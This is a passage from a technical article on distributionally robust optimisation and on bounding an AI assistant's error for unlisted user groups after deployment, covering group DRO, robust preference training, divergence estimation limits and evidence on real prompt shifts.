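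For less flexible models with a single numerical output, they prove that wherever DRO training converges, ordinary training could also converge if it used a steeper loss, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The resulting classifier may have a better worst-case log loss without being any more accurate for a group that becomes common after release.

The positive results above don't contradict this. Straight lines and simple next-word models cannot fit both groups perfectly, so a steeper loss changes which group they fit better. Whether it helps in practice depends on whether the developer's model faces such a conflict. If a group gets bad answers because the data contain too few of its requests, reweighting the data adds no information about what those users need.

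A large network can also fit every training example almost perfectly. Every weighted average of the training losses is then near zero, so DRO has little left to reduce, even if the network still fails a minority on new requests. Stopping training early or limiting the size of the weights can keep some training losses high enough for reweighting to have an effect. Another remedy is to measure losses on held-out examples and correct the network where those losses are high.

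### Outliers and wrong labels

DRO gives the most weight to examples with the highest losses, and these are often the ones with wrong labels. If 1% of labels are wrong and the model disagrees with all of them, they fill a fifth of the worst 5%. If 5% are wrong, the worst 5% can consist entirely of mislabelled examples. The model then learns to repeat the labellers' mistakes. The squared excess loss makes this problem worse, because a confident correct answer to a mislabelled example has an especially high loss.

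DRO is vulnerable to outliers, including examples with wrong labels, because it seeks out the extreme cases that classical robust statistics ignores. Hu and colleagues warn of this problem for regression and advise extra care to remove outliers, while Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge it as a major open question. A developer could discard the 1% of examples with the highest losses before computing the worst case. That protects the model against wrong labels, but it also removes a genuine 1% minority whom the model always fails. Having people recheck these examples is safer, and a training set of 60,000 would have only 600 to recheck.

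Restricting how the data can shift also helps. Hu and colleagues propose reweighting whole categories of data, which the developer has to define, instead of individual examples. One wrong label then affects the result only through its category's average.

### Training on named groups

*Group DRO*, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, minimises the highest average loss among named groups. It needs a group label for each training example and does not use an f-divergence ball around individual requests.

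Even with labels, the gains can be small. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions from hospital records. They used three databases of about 212,000, 21,000 and 31,000 patients, grouped by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. They tried separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing settings by the worst group's results, and five versions of group DRO. With few exceptions, none of these beat ordinary training on all patients, either for the whole population, for each group or for the worst group.

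In one exception, balanced sampling made predicted risks of death more accurate for Black patients, lowering their average calibration error by 0.35 percentage points from 0.65. Most versions of DRO made little difference, and some made predictions worse for younger patients when the groups were defined by age.

Part of the difficulty is that log loss depends to some extent on how uncertain an outcome is. In the largest database, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that simply predicted each group's rate would have a log loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger. DRO therefore focuses on older patients even if their deaths can't be predicted any better. One of the five versions subtracts this baseline from each group's loss, and it did the least damage in the comparison by age. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that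 helping badly served groups may require more data or less noisy measurements, and the digit experiment also suggests this.

Group DRO also gives no direct protection to groups missing from the list. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% and 4% in two listed groups and 8% in an unlisted group. Another has 7% in both listed groups and 20% in the unlisted one. The second model is better by group DRO's criterion because its worst error in a listed group is lower. If the unlisted group makes up a tenth of users and the listed groups are equally large, the first model is better by ERM's criterion because its average error is lower.

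Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that this risk is general. In any division of a population into two or more groups, there is at least one group whose omission from the list has one of two results. Either the ERM model is already optimal for the remaining groups, so group DRO offers no advantage, or some model that is optimal for them serves the omitted group worse than the ERM model does. The theorem doesn't imply that every omission causes harm.

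### Training without group labels

Gourabathina and colleagues also compared methods that receive no group labels, the situation closest to the evaluator's. One was training on CVaR, whose ambiguity set matches her definition of a group. They averaged three runs on each of seven datasets. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, which they identified only for the final test. The last column is their own method, MARLA.

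| Dataset | ERM | CVaR training | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE (heart patients) | 93.3% | 88.7% | 94.2% |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 72.1% | 38.3% | 78.2% |
| Waterbirds (bird photos) | 69.1% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 57.6% | 60.2% | 82.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 63.2% | 62.9% | 71.6% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 66.4% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 50.2% | 75.3% |

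CVaR training beat ERM on three datasets and lost on four, twice by a wide margin. On the X-rays it also lowered average accuracy from 89% to 74%. The choice of settings explains some of this variation. Without group labels, the team chose settings by accuracy on the worst class of outcome. When they used patients' race instead, CVaR's worst-group accuracy on MIMIC-IV rose from 38% to 76%. But when they used age on GRACE, it fell to 48%, compared with 91% for ERM. A developer who cannot check the groups therefore takes a considerable risk by switching to CVaR.

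MARLA starts from an ERM model trained on 80% of the training data and uses its predictions on the other 20%. Using held-out examples reduces the problem of a network that has memorised its training data. MARLA gives more weight to held-out examples where the model assigned a low probability to the correct label, and the weights are capped so that a few extreme examples cannot dominate. It then finds the few directions in the model's internal features along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and learns a small correction along these directions only.

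The method does not minimise the bound from any f-divergence ball, so its strong results come without a worst-case guarantee. It can still misclassify noisy labels as a badly served group, and it can't make up for information missing from the original model's features. It also relies on the assumption that failures lie along a few shared directions, so a group with many unrelated kinds of failure might gain much less.

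### Language models

Several recent methods apply DRO to training language models on people's preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Its loss is high when the model's ranking of the two answers differs from the recorded preference. Minimising the average loss favours the majority's tastes.

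Xu and colleagues propose two robust versions of DPO. KLDPO uses a KL ball and weights each pair in proportion to e^(loss/τ), where τ is a temperature the developer chooses. If τ is 0.05, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about seven times the weight. WDPO uses a *Wasserstein* ball, which limits how far probability can move and so, unlike a KL ball, can include cases absent from the data. WDPO approximates the worst case by adding a penalty when small changes to an example would change its loss a lot.

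They first trained a small model, GPT-2, on preferences that a program generated from scores for fear and anger in the text, then tested it on different mixtures of the two. The robust versions remained stable as the mixture changed, while ordinary DPO got worse. They also trained Llama models on preferences from an automated scorer and tested them on public benchmarks. With a τ of 0.01, KLDPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions from 0.62 to 0.75 and for mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22, but its score on multi-step reasoning problems fell from 0.44 to 0.36. These experiments changed the task and the scoring rule, so they give little evidence about how the method would treat an unlisted group of people.

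KLDPO also fixes τ instead of the radius. The KL divergence of the weighted data from the original data therefore changes as the losses change during training, so no single minimum group size applies to the whole run. The developer can compute this divergence, r, for the finished model. By the formula for the radius, the smallest group covered then makes up a share e^(−r) of the data. However, this covers only groups within the preference data, and the loss measures disagreement with recorded preferences, not whether answers are correct.

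*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) replaces DPO with a method that predicts the difference in reward between two answers, in chi-square, KL and Wasserstein versions. Xu and colleagues had proved that the error in the trained parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it would take 16 times the data. Sahu and Wells prove a rate of n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error would take only four times the data. The same argument improves the rate for KLDPO and WDPO, so the slower rate came from the earlier proof, not from the methods. Both proofs assume a model much simpler than a real language model.

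In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) combine named groups with Wasserstein balls. Training guards against changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts each group sends, and in which answers its members prefer. The developer sets a separate radius for each kind of change. Unlike group DRO, the method does not assume that each group's requests stay the same, but it still needs group labels. Its theoretical error also depends on the number of examples from the smallest group.

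*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts group DRO to reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The model attempts each problem several times and learns from which attempts succeed. The method sorts problems into bins by recent success rate and gives more weight to bins with high average loss. Averaging losses within each bin keeps common but easy problems from dominating. A companion method gives harder bins more attempts instead of more weight.

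In what Panaganti and colleagues call a toy study on MATH, a set of competition problems, their method raised the worst group's first-attempt success rate to 39.6%, from 33.9% with ordinary training. A simpler form of group DRO reached 37.7%. For the main experiments, they report average results instead. The share of benchmark problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 56.3% to 63.7%. They report each run at its best checkpoint, which may overstate the results. The bins contain problems of similar difficulty and change as the model improves, so better results in the hardest bin do not show that any group of users gets better answers.

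| Training method | What it guards against | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| KLDPO (Xu and colleagues) | KL ball around the preference data | No |
| WDPO (Xu and colleagues) | Wasserstein ball around the preference data | No |
| Reward regression (Sahu and Wells) | Chi-square, KL or Wasserstein ball | No |
| TPO (Jian and Yang) | Changes in the mix of named groups and Wasserstein shifts within them | Yes |
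| Reasoning (Panaganti and colleagues) | Changes in the mix of difficulty bins | No, computed from success rates |

Only the KL and chi-square versions use the kind of ball that the evaluator can use to bound the error of every unlisted group above a chosen share of the data.

### Testing the retrained model

A low training objective does not certify the model's worst-group error. A network that has memorised its training data has a worst-case loss of zero over every ball, however badly it performs on new requests. Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee for trained models is far too loose to replace a test. For a loss of at most 1, a smooth model with 1,000 parameters, 10,000 examples and groups of 5%, the guarantee's margin is about 3,400.

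The developer therefore has to give the finished model to the evaluator, who computes a new bound from requests that were not used in training or in choosing η. The evaluator also needs to choose the loss beforehand, because the same retraining can look like a success under one loss and a failure under another. In the simulation by Peet-Pare and colleagues, DRO reduced the minority's error rate from 46% to 33%, but the average error rate nearly doubled, which raised the right-or-wrong bound for groups of 20% from 83% to 100%. A certificate based on that bound would have favoured the model trained without DRO, despite its higher error rate for the minority.

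With a graded loss, the certificate can reflect the improvement. Suppose that, in the earlier graded-loss example, retraining lowers the dialect group's loss from 0.3 to 0.2 and raises everyone else's from 0.1 to 0.12. The average loss rises from 0.11 to 0.124. But on a fresh sample of the same size and mix, with η fixed at 0.15, Gaffke's bound gives a limit of 0.21 for every 5% group, down from 0.31.

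## When the deployed population lies outside the ball

The evaluator's certificate bounds the error rate at 45% in every group that makes up at least 5% of the pilot's requests. After general release, people who took no part in the pilot start using the assistant, and their requests may not form such a group. Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee holds as long as Q stays within the chosen radius of P. A real change of users can break that condition in several ways, some of which do not appear in the service's logs.

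### Requests that never occur in the test population

Suppose the pilot ran only in English and Spanish, and 1% of requests after release are in Tamil. The chi-square and KL divergences are then infinite, even though the other 99% of requests have not changed. The same is true for any population Q with requests that never occur under P. Such a Q is not *absolutely continuous* with respect to P.

With a chi-square ball, a tiny share of Tamil in the pilot is not much better than none. If one pilot request in a million had been in Tamil, the chi-square divergence would be about 100, five times the radius that covers every 5% group. The KL divergence would be only 0.08, well inside its radius of 3.00, and Q would leave the KL ball only if the pilot share of Tamil fell to about 10^−133.

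Kuhn and colleagues give a general test for whether a ball can contain populations with new requests. If f(t)/t grows without limit as t grows, as it does for chi-square and KL, the ball excludes every such population. For total variation, f(t)/t levels off at one half, so new requests add only a finite amount to the divergence. It also levels off for Cressie-Read divergences with k between 0 and 1. Unlike the Neyman chi-square and the likelihood divergence, these also stay finite for groups that never send some kinds of request.

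Admitting new requests can raise the bound under any of these divergences, because the evaluator has no losses for them and must assume the largest loss possible. Many published formulas avoid this by using a restricted ball, which leaves out new requests even for total variation. The restriction doesn't change her bound for right-or-wrong losses, because the worst distribution can already reach a loss of 1 by repeating the pilot's errors. For graded losses, it can lower the bound. In the earlier example where a dialect group scores 0.3 and everyone else 0.1, the restricted bound at a total variation radius of 0.05 is 0.12, and the full bound is 0.155. Code that only reweights the sampled losses returns the restricted bound, whether or not its user meant to exclude new requests.

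A simpler way to handle new requests is to split them off. Let ε be their share of Q, and let B be a limit on the error rate among the remaining, familiar requests. Even if the model gets every new request wrong,

error rate under Q ≤ (1 − ε)B + ε.

The table uses the evaluator's limits of 2.25% for the pilot population and 45% for its 5% groups. The 45% limit applies if no familiar request is more than 20 times as likely in the familiar part of Q as in the pilot.

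| Share of new requests, ε | Limit if familiar requests keep the pilot's mix | Limit if familiar requests could come from any 5% group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25% | 45% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 46% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 48% |
| 20% | 22% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The small increases at the top of the table are averages over everyone. For a group that sends only Tamil requests, ε is 1 and the limit is 100%, however rare Tamil is in the total. Reweighting the pilot data cannot lower that limit. One of the impossibility results in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, is that making two populations look alike cannot create labels where the original data had none. Wasserstein balls do contain new requests, but defining one requires a measure of how similar two requests are.

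The evaluator would also find it hard to tell which requests are new. Long prompts rarely repeat, so almost every prompt after release is missing from her sample, even if the population hasn't changed. In practice she would have to define "new" by recorded attributes such as language. If a language is absent from 10,000 pilot requests, its share of P is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, but it may still be above zero.

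### When the same request has a different right answer

A pilot user in the United States asks which number to call in an emergency, and the grader accepts 911. After release, someone in Britain types the same words and gets the same reply, so the logs of the two exchanges look identical, but the right answer in Britain is 999.

To allow for this, the analyst has to define P and Q over pairs of a request and the right answer for the person who sent it. Duchi and Namkoong's ball works this way, since it covers shifts in inputs and outcomes together. If British users made up 5% of the pilot, the question paired with 999 occurs under P, and the certificate covers them. If the pilot had no British users, that pair has zero probability under P, so the divergence between the distributions of pairs is infinite, even though the divergence between the distributions of request texts may be zero.

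Unlabelled requests alone cannot determine a model's error under Q. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an analyst who knows P completely, including labels, and the exact distribution of inputs under Q. They prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, she can determine its accuracy under Q only if this knowledge and her assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relationship between inputs and correct labels under Q. They illustrate this with two common assumptions about the shift that fit the same unlabelled data but imply different error rates.

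A small example with the same structure is an assistant that is meant to flag messages from people who need urgent medical help, and flags exactly those that mention pain. In the pilot, 10% of messages are urgent, and 80% of urgent messages and 20% of the others mention pain. The error rate is therefore 20%, and 26% of all messages mention pain. After release, half of all messages mention pain.

One explanation is that emergencies have become more common, while urgent and non-urgent messages each read as they did before. Half the messages are then urgent, and the error rate is still 20%. Alternatively, people may mention pain more often, and a message that mentions it is as likely to be urgent as it was in the pilot. In that case, 69% of the flags are false alarms, and the overall error rate is 36%. The messages alone fit both explanations equally well. Without either assumption, the error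 rate could be anything.

Garg and colleagues also offer a practical estimator. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of pilot answers below it equals the pilot error rate, then uses the share of new answers below that threshold as the estimated error rate. In their experiments on image and language datasets, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but they stress that it must fail for some shifts. The emergency number is one such case, because the model is just as confident in 911 when the user is in Britain, so the estimate would not change. The method could help the evaluator monitor the service, but it can't support a certificate.

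A well-known bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues has a separate term for changes in the right answers. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) states a version for yes-or-no classification, in which the new error rate is at most the old one, plus twice the total variation between the two populations' inputs, plus the average disagreement between the old and new right answers. The factor of two is unnecessary for a loss between 0 and 1. Without it, if the old error rate is 2%, total variation is 3% and the right answer has changed for 1% of requests, the new error rate is at most 6%. Measuring that 1% requires graded answers from the new population.

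With some graded answers from both populations, an analyst can separate these effects after the fact. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) examine a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method trains a classifier to predict which state a record came from, then compares the model's error rates in the two states, giving most weight to records that the classifier cannot place confidently. This comparison isolates changes in the relationship between people's characteristics and employment. They attribute the rest of the drop to a different mix of people, including kinds of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia. A ball around the pilot's requests allows for familiar requests becoming more common, but not for changed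 answers or requests that the pilot never contained.

### Why long requests leave the ball

Even if every request after release could have occurred in the pilot, small differences in how people write can add up to a very large divergence. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If the tokens in a request are independent, 1 plus the request's chi-square divergence equals the product, over all its tokens, of 1 plus each token's divergence. A request of 1,000 such tokens, each with a divergence of 0.01, therefore has a divergence of 1.01^1000 − 1, or about 21,000.

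A divergence of 0.01 is a modest change. It arises, for instance, if a yes-or-no feature of a token has a 50% chance of being present under P and 55% under Q. KL divergence adds over independent parts instead of multiplying. Total variation has no such rule, according to the lecture notes *f-Divergence*, but it approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. The table shows all three for this example, with approximate values for total variation.

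| Number of tokens | Chi-square | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 18.8 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 5.0 | 0.89 |
| Radius that covers every 5% group | 19 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The population leaves the chi-square ball after about 300 tokens and the KL ball after about 600. For the population to stay within the chi-square radius for 1,000 tokens, the 50% feature could rise to only 52.7%. Real tokens depend on one another, so these figures illustrate the effect and don't estimate it for any actual service.

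*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows the same tension in medical and social research. Researchers who compare treated with untreated people often assume that the likelihood ratio between the two populations is bounded. That assumption caps the total divergence at a fixed level, however many characteristics the researchers record. As they record more, the average amount each one adds to the divergence must therefore shrink towards zero.

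A dialect group that makes up 5% of the pilot stays in the ball however long its requests are. The chain rule for KL divergence, which also holds for dependent tokens, adds up how much each token distinguishes Q from P, given all the tokens before it. The first few sentences usually reveal the dialect. After that, the likely next words are almost the same in the whole pilot as in the dialect group, because nearly everyone in the pilot who starts that way speaks the dialect, so later tokens add very little. If nobody in the pilot used the dialect, every sentence can add to the total.

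D'Amour and colleagues identify an exception. If two populations differ only through a simple summary of the data, the divergence between them does not depend on the data's length. For example, if releasing the model changes the mix of topics but people write about each topic exactly as before, the divergence between full requests equals the divergence between the two mixes. In the earlier case of coding, translation and medical requests, it would be 1.08 for prompts of any length.

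### Only the losses have to stay in the ball

The evaluator can address all of these objections by putting the ball around the distribution of losses instead of the distribution of requests, since the average loss depends on the requests only through their losses. Her bound then holds for any population whose loss distribution is within the radius, even if its request distribution is not.

The guarantee requires only that the distribution of losses lie within the ball, which is a much weaker condition than requiring the same of the requests. Grouping together all requests with the same loss can never increase an f-divergence, and often greatly reduces it. Suppose the pilot contained no Tamil requests, and the deployed model gets 3% of them wrong. The chi-square divergence of the Tamil requests from the pilot's is infinite, but the divergence between their losses is only 0.005 if the pilot's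 error rate was 2%. New languages, changed answers and long prompts therefore don't invalidate the guarantee as long as the error rate stays low enough.

However, "low enough" turns out to be the whole content of the condition. With error rates p under P and q under Q, the chi-square divergence between the losses is

(q − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

When the pilot error rate p is 2% and the radius is 19, the chi-square divergence computed from p and the deployed error rate q is within the radius exactly when q is at most 63%, which is the chi-square bound. For CVaR at 5%, errors must be at most 20 times as common as in the pilot, so q must be at most 40%.

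The same holds for every f-divergence. The divergence between the losses is zero when q equals p, and because f is convex, it never falls as q rises further above p. The worst-case bound is the largest q that keeps this divergence within the radius. For any error rate above the pilot's, assuming that the losses stay in the ball is therefore the same as assuming that the error rate does not exceed the bound, so the evaluator cannot use the first assumption to justify the second. An error rate far below the pilot's could also fall outside a very small ball, but it would still satisfy the bound.

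For graded losses, the bound is guaranteed to hold if the new population's losses lie inside the ball around the pilot's, but it can also hold if they don't. In the example with scores of 0.1 and 0.3, a new population might score 0.2 on every answer. Its average is below the bound of 0.3, but its losses are infinitely far from the pilot's because nobody in the pilot scored 0.2. Checking whether the losses lie inside the ball still requires graded answers from the new population.

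If she has such answers, she can use them directly. Suppose she grades 60 randomly chosen Tamil requests and finds no errors. With 95% confidence, the error rate for Tamil requests is below 4.9%. She would need a ball again only to cover unlisted groups among the Tamil speakers, with the 60 requests as the new test sample. For groups that make up 5% of Tamil requests, dividing the unrounded limit by 0.05 gives a limit of 97%.

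### Why the evaluator cannot measure the distance

She could try to avoid the circularity by assuming that the correct answer to each request does not change, then using ungraded logs to check whether the distribution of requests stays within the radius. This would test the condition, if anyone could carry it out.

Suppose she has a million requests from after release. A kind of request that makes up one in a hundred million would probably not appear among them, but if it never occurs under P, the chi-square and KL divergences are infinite. No finite sample can exclude this possibility, so without further assumptions no method can give a useful upper confidence limit on either divergence. Both can be infinite even though, by the ε formula, such rare requests could raise the error rate by at most a millionth of a percentage point.

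Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) prove in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that no estimator of KL divergence has a finite worst-case error, even when there are only two kinds of request. In a case like the one in their proof, one kind makes up half of the deployed requests. Its share of the test distribution might be one in a million, which gives a KL divergence of 6.2, or so close to zero that the divergence is 250,000. Either way, a sample of 10,000 test requests will almost certainly contain none of that kind.

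Estimation becomes possible if the analyst assumes a limit on the likelihood ratio. For 1,000 kinds of request and a ratio of at most 20, Bu and colleagues' simplest reliable estimator needs far more than 20,000 test requests and far more than 1,000 deployment requests. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) derives limits under the same kind of restriction, and *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that a nearest-neighbour method comes close to the best possible rate for continuous data. These results don't help the evaluator verify her condition, because if she knew that the ratio never exceeded 20, she would already know that Q satisfies her definition of a 5% group.

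Data can sometimes show that the deployed population Q lies outside the certified class. If the likelihood ratio of Q to the pilot population never exceeds 20, no program given equal numbers of pilot and deployed requests can tell them apart more than 97.5% of the time. A program that reliably reached 99% on fresh requests would therefore prove that Q is not a group making up at least 5% of the pilot population. Accuracy of 80% would not settle the question, since a better program might exist.

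The number of requests she samples limits how large a divergence she can demonstrate in this way. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) studies lower confidence bounds on KL divergence that make no assumptions about the distributions. Even if she knew Q perfectly, a 95% lower bound based on N requests from P would be below log N in at least 80% of samples. For 10,000 requests, log N is 9.2 nats.

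The proof mixes Q into P with a share of 1/N. The divergence of Q from this mixture is at most log N, but a sample of N requests from the mixture has at least a one in four chance of containing none from the added Q. Here log N is 9.2, which is above the ball's KL radius of 3.00, so the theorem does not rule out using the sample to show that the deployed population lies outside the ball.

### Adapting to a population without labels

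Research on *domain adaptation*, which tries to fit a model to a new population using labels from an old one, has reached similar conclusions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that even if the right answer for each input stays the same, success can't be guaranteed unless the two populations' inputs are similar and some model in the class under consideration does well on both populations. The paper also shows that reweighting the old data to resemble the new inputs can greatly improve the model in one task and badly damage it in another, when nothing in the training data distinguishes the two tasks.

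Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that this is true even if no input is more than twice as likely in the new population as in the old one, and a very simple rule makes no errors in the new population.

If the likelihood ratio is at most 2, the evaluator can guarantee that the new error rate is at most double the old one. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because a valid guarantee may not help the developer choose a model. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half of all possible requests and "no" for the rest, and the developer can choose only between a model that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". After release, users send requests from one half only. One of the models is then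 perfect, but the developer can't tell which until a new request matches one with a known answer. With a trillion possible requests and samples of 10,000 from each population, the chance of any match is about one in 10,000. Both models have an error rate of 50% on the old population, so the evaluator's bound is 100% for each.

More encouragingly, Ben-David and Urner also show that in some settings most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the new population, which are often much cheaper to collect. This result helps a developer whose assumptions hold, but it doesn't give the evaluator a way to check those assumptions.

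### The guarantee that remains

The evaluator doesn't need to estimate any divergence for a group that made up at least 5% of the pilot. The 45% limit still applies to that group after release, however long its requests are, provided its mix of requests, their correct answers and the model stay the same.

The limit also holds for any population made up of such groups in new proportions, because an average of error rates below 45% is below 45%.

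## How real user populations shift, and choosing the radius from that evidence

When a population is not made up of groups from the pilot, the evaluator has to judge how far it is likely to differ from the pilot. She can use published evidence from researchers and AI companies on how much real requests change, and check how well a given radius would have worked on differences she has already seen.

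### Shifts in real prompts

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026). Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI models that people agreed to share in return for free access. From 479,000 English conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, they built 192 pairs of populations that differ in time, user group or place. The user groups differ in how early people joined and how many prompts they send per day. The nine places include California, Moscow and Tokyo.

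They measured the overlap between two populations with MAUVE, a score that compares how two sets of texts spread over clusters of similar texts. It is close to 1 when the sets look alike and close to 0 when they barely overlap.

To see whether the shifts matter, they fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 sets of prompts and answers, which gave 81 models. For each pair of populations, a model trained on the first and a model trained on the second both answered 100 prompts from the second, and GPT-4o judged which answer to each prompt was better.

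| What differs | MAUVE overlap | Model from the other population lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random splits) | 0.96 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The *loss rate* is the share of these contests that the model from the other population lost, which is different from its error rate. If both models answer 98% of requests correctly but the judge prefers the rival's fuller answers 88% of the time, the loss rate is 88% and each model's error rate is 2%. Two models that get everything wrong could tie every time. The paper's headline 73% average loss is an average of loss rates, not a fall in accuracy, so the evaluator can't use it in a bound.

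The loss rates are also hard to attribute to the shift. Prompts overlapped less over time than between user groups, yet the loss rate over time was half as high. A model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts, although the overlap between the two sets was 0.54, the same as the average over time. One reason for the lower loss rate over time is that the two models in a time comparison share some of their source data. For prompts from month 5, for example, one model might train on months 0 to 2 and the other on months 0 to 5. Seegmiller and Preum also report no loss rate for random splits, which would show how often a model loses when nothing has shifted.

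A few prolific users may have shaped some of the regional samples. Among the published examples, two prompts from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about American college sport, and two from Massachusetts are requests for "vividly detailed" stories. A prompt in French from Paris got through the English-only filter. The models were small and each learned from only 5,000 or 10,000 prompts, so a large assistant trained on far more varied data may well be less sensitive. The automated judge also adds some uncertainty.

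Even so, the study is good evidence that prompts change measurably, and that the change grows with time. In a sample of the most distinctive prompts, later ones tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions. But the evaluator can't convert a MAUVE score into a radius. MAUVE compares each population with mixtures of the two, so it stays finite even when the chi-square and KL divergences are infinite. It also groups prompts into clusters and ignores any differences within them.

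Prompts from a public benchmark probably differ more from users' real queries than a pilot sample does. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The average similarity was 0.19 within the benchmarks but 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Some gap is expected because the benchmarks imitate attackers, and most users aren't attackers. But a test on such prompts can bound the rate of harm after release only if the evaluator adds an assumption that links the two populations.

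### Who uses assistants, and how fast the mix changes

AI companies publish figures for broad categories of use, which reveal less about each request but cover many more people. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) compares conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product, in November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%. Anthropic attributes the changes partly to student holidays, partly to coding work moving to its other products, and partly to an influx of more casual users.

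These changes are small compared with the balls discussed so far. If work made up the remaining 46% in both months, the chi-square divergence of February from November is 0.04, and no category became more than 1.2 times as common. With a radius of 0.04, the evaluator's bound would be 4.8% instead of 63%. However, 0.04 is only a minimum for the shift in full requests, because merging requests into three categories can hide any amount of change within "personal use".

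The mix can change more within a week than it did over those three months. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a chi-square divergence of about 0.1. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An evaluator who collected her whole sample on weekdays in May would give too little weight to personal and tax requests. Spreading the sample over weekdays, weekends and known seasonal peaks takes little extra work and removes these predictable shifts.

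Differences between countries are larger. In 2025, Anthropic divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was 4.6 for Singapore and 2.9 for Canada, but 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. If Nigeria's share of use rose to match its share of that population, it would grow fivefold. India was already among the five countries with the most total use in the figures Anthropic (2026) published in January. Tasks also differ by country, because although software engineering came first almost everywhere, people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average (Anthropic, 2025).

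Ratios of five or six are well below the evaluator's certificate limit of 20. But these ratios are for whole countries or tasks, and the certificate covers a fivefold increase in Nigerian requests only if the pilot included Nigerian requests like the new ones.

Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* reports, from OpenAI's data, that over half of active ChatGPT users on consumer plans now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* explains that each user is counted under the language of the largest share of their messages. The figures exclude business and education accounts, but an English-only study would still miss the main language of over half the users they cover. OpenAI also offers downloadable data on use by country, age group and topic, from which an evaluator could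 calculate how far each mix shifts from one quarter to the next.

### Changed inputs or changed answers

When only the mix of requests changes, the evaluator can correct for it by reweighting the error rates she measured for each language or task. Reweighting fails if people with the same recorded attributes start to get worse answers.

A pilot full of experienced users could make a model look better than it will after release, because new users may have less success with it. In Anthropic's March data, conversations of people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about five percentage points more often than those of newer users. The gap was about three points among people doing the same task, and about four when the comparison also accounted for model, type of use and country, so recorded attributes explained little of it. Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and some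 dissatisfied users will have left before reaching six months, so the gap may not mean that people improve with practice. The cause matters less to an evaluator than the gap itself.

Studies of tabular data, such as census records, also find changes that reweighting cannot fix. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Jiashuo Liu and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that the most common kind was a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The employment model that did worse in Maryland than in West Virginia is a similar case.

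Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, offer some hope of predicting the part that reweighting misses. They analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they predicted the second site's result using the full results from the first but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and political views, from the second. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the second site's result less than 95% of the time, even after they adjusted for these characteristics, and the adjustment sometimes made coverage worse.

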